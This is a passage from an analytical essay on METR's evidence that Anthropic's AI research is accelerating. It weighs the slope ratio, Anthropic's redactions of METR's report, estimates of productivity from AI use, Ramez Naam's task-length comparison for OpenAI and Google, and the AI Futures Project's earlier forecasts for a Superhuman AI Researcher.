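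The increase from 1.7 to 1.9 is better evidence. If the breakpoint and the earlier line stay the same, new models can raise the ratio only if they lie, on average, above the line that gave 1.7. At the start of September, that line was almost nine points above the old trend. If there had been only a single step of 5.5 points, the new models would have been well below that line and would have lowered the ratio.

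This supports thezvi's conclusion that one step at Mythos Preview can't explain the data, but it doesn't rule out a second step, since two steps half a year apart look much like a steeper slope over one year. METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which makes two jumps in model size a less likely explanation. If there were two steps, the next few models should stay about the same distance above the old trend. If the slope is steeper, they should rise about one more point above it every month.

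### Evidence that METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made, and it acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this drawback in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster.

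The AECI covers mostly tasks with checkable answers. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the acceleration might not extend to messier work that is harder to define. Anthropic's benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models.

A slope ratio divides the recent rate by the earlier one, so it depends equally on both. METR thinks that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a more typical rate for the company was 20% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.6. METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the assessment ended and AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

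Company reports can lag behind internal progress too. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR compared public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

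### Did the use of AI cause the acceleration?

The AECI can show that scores rose faster, but not why. METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but called this figure substantially uncertain. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The 80% therefore applies to the pace at the end of the period and not to the ratio of 1.9, which covers the whole year.

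The published evidence is weaker for the causal claim than for the acceleration. In informal polls, staff who used Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because staff had put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals is not the same as speeding up the company.

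Code output gives a lower estimate. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) used the same figure to calculate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. Even if the conclusion is right, doubling researchers' output would not double the overall pace of progress.

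According to Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI.

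### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam's comparison of METR's chart with internal data from OpenAI and Google raises the separate question of whether faster progress on benchmarks carries over to real work. Google's figures cover only one period, so only OpenAI's can show growth.

Naam's 33-fold gap for OpenAI compares the company's data with an extrapolation. Naam puts OpenAI's agents at 16 minutes at 80% success, and 33 times that is almost nine hours. But the last measurement on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is about four hours, for Mythos Preview. Compared with that measurement, the gap is about 15-fold.

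The 16 minutes already include an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for failures of the AI's tools. Such problems shorten an 80% horizon far more than a 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, a model then has to succeed on 94% of the rest. If each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third, these failures reduce the measured 80% horizon by a factor of about 11, and the 50% horizon by a factor of less than 2. A small error in the adjustment can therefore change Naam's figure a lot.

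OpenAI's report supports Naam's claim about the direction of the trend. The 50% horizon implied by its success rates grew by a factor of 2.6 from March to October 2026, while METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have given a factor of 3.8. The gap between that horizon and METR's trend therefore widened by almost half.

The usual reply is that the two series measure different things. METR times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI estimates the length of work its own researchers chose to delegate. Naam accepts that METR expected a gap of up to tenfold between newcomers and experts, but points out that the observed gaps are larger. If the gap on comparable work is also widening, the benchmark trend is too steep for forecasting real work.

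Neither series measures how fast a company improves its next model. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, not by completing projects alone. An assistant that is reliable only on short tasks can still save a lot of time if researchers use it all day. Naam's data therefore count more against forecasts that AI will soon complete months of work by itself than against METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace.

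### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because it had added three newly tested models and assumed a shorter doubling time. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly earlier dates.

The change in November was much larger and concerned a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027, unless companies deliberately and substantially slow down. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually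 all tasks before 2028.

They name METR's report as the single biggest source of the change. From it they estimate that AI is currently speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. This is a different quantity from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card, which includes acceleration from every cause. METR's two estimates give about the same result when combined:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November. When the forecasters kept only the simulated futures that matched it, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. The date moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Because the filter keeps only futures that were very unlikely under the model, an error in the 1.7 figure would change the result substantially.

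METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's total acceleration were as low as 1.3. If AI still accounted for 80% of it, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.24, which is close to the forecasters' own figure for May.

The forecast's other methods give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so it doesn't depend on the filter alone. But these methods are not independent checks, because several of them will be wrong in the same direction if Anthropic is unusual. One extends Anthropic's own data on how much of its research is done by AI, and another assumes that the recent faster pace will continue.

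In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Thezvi agrees that forecasts should have moved to earlier dates, but thinks this should have happened months before, because OpenAI and Anthropic had already described similar progress. Thezvi also asks whether forecasters are really so sensitive to the exact points on the AECI chart.
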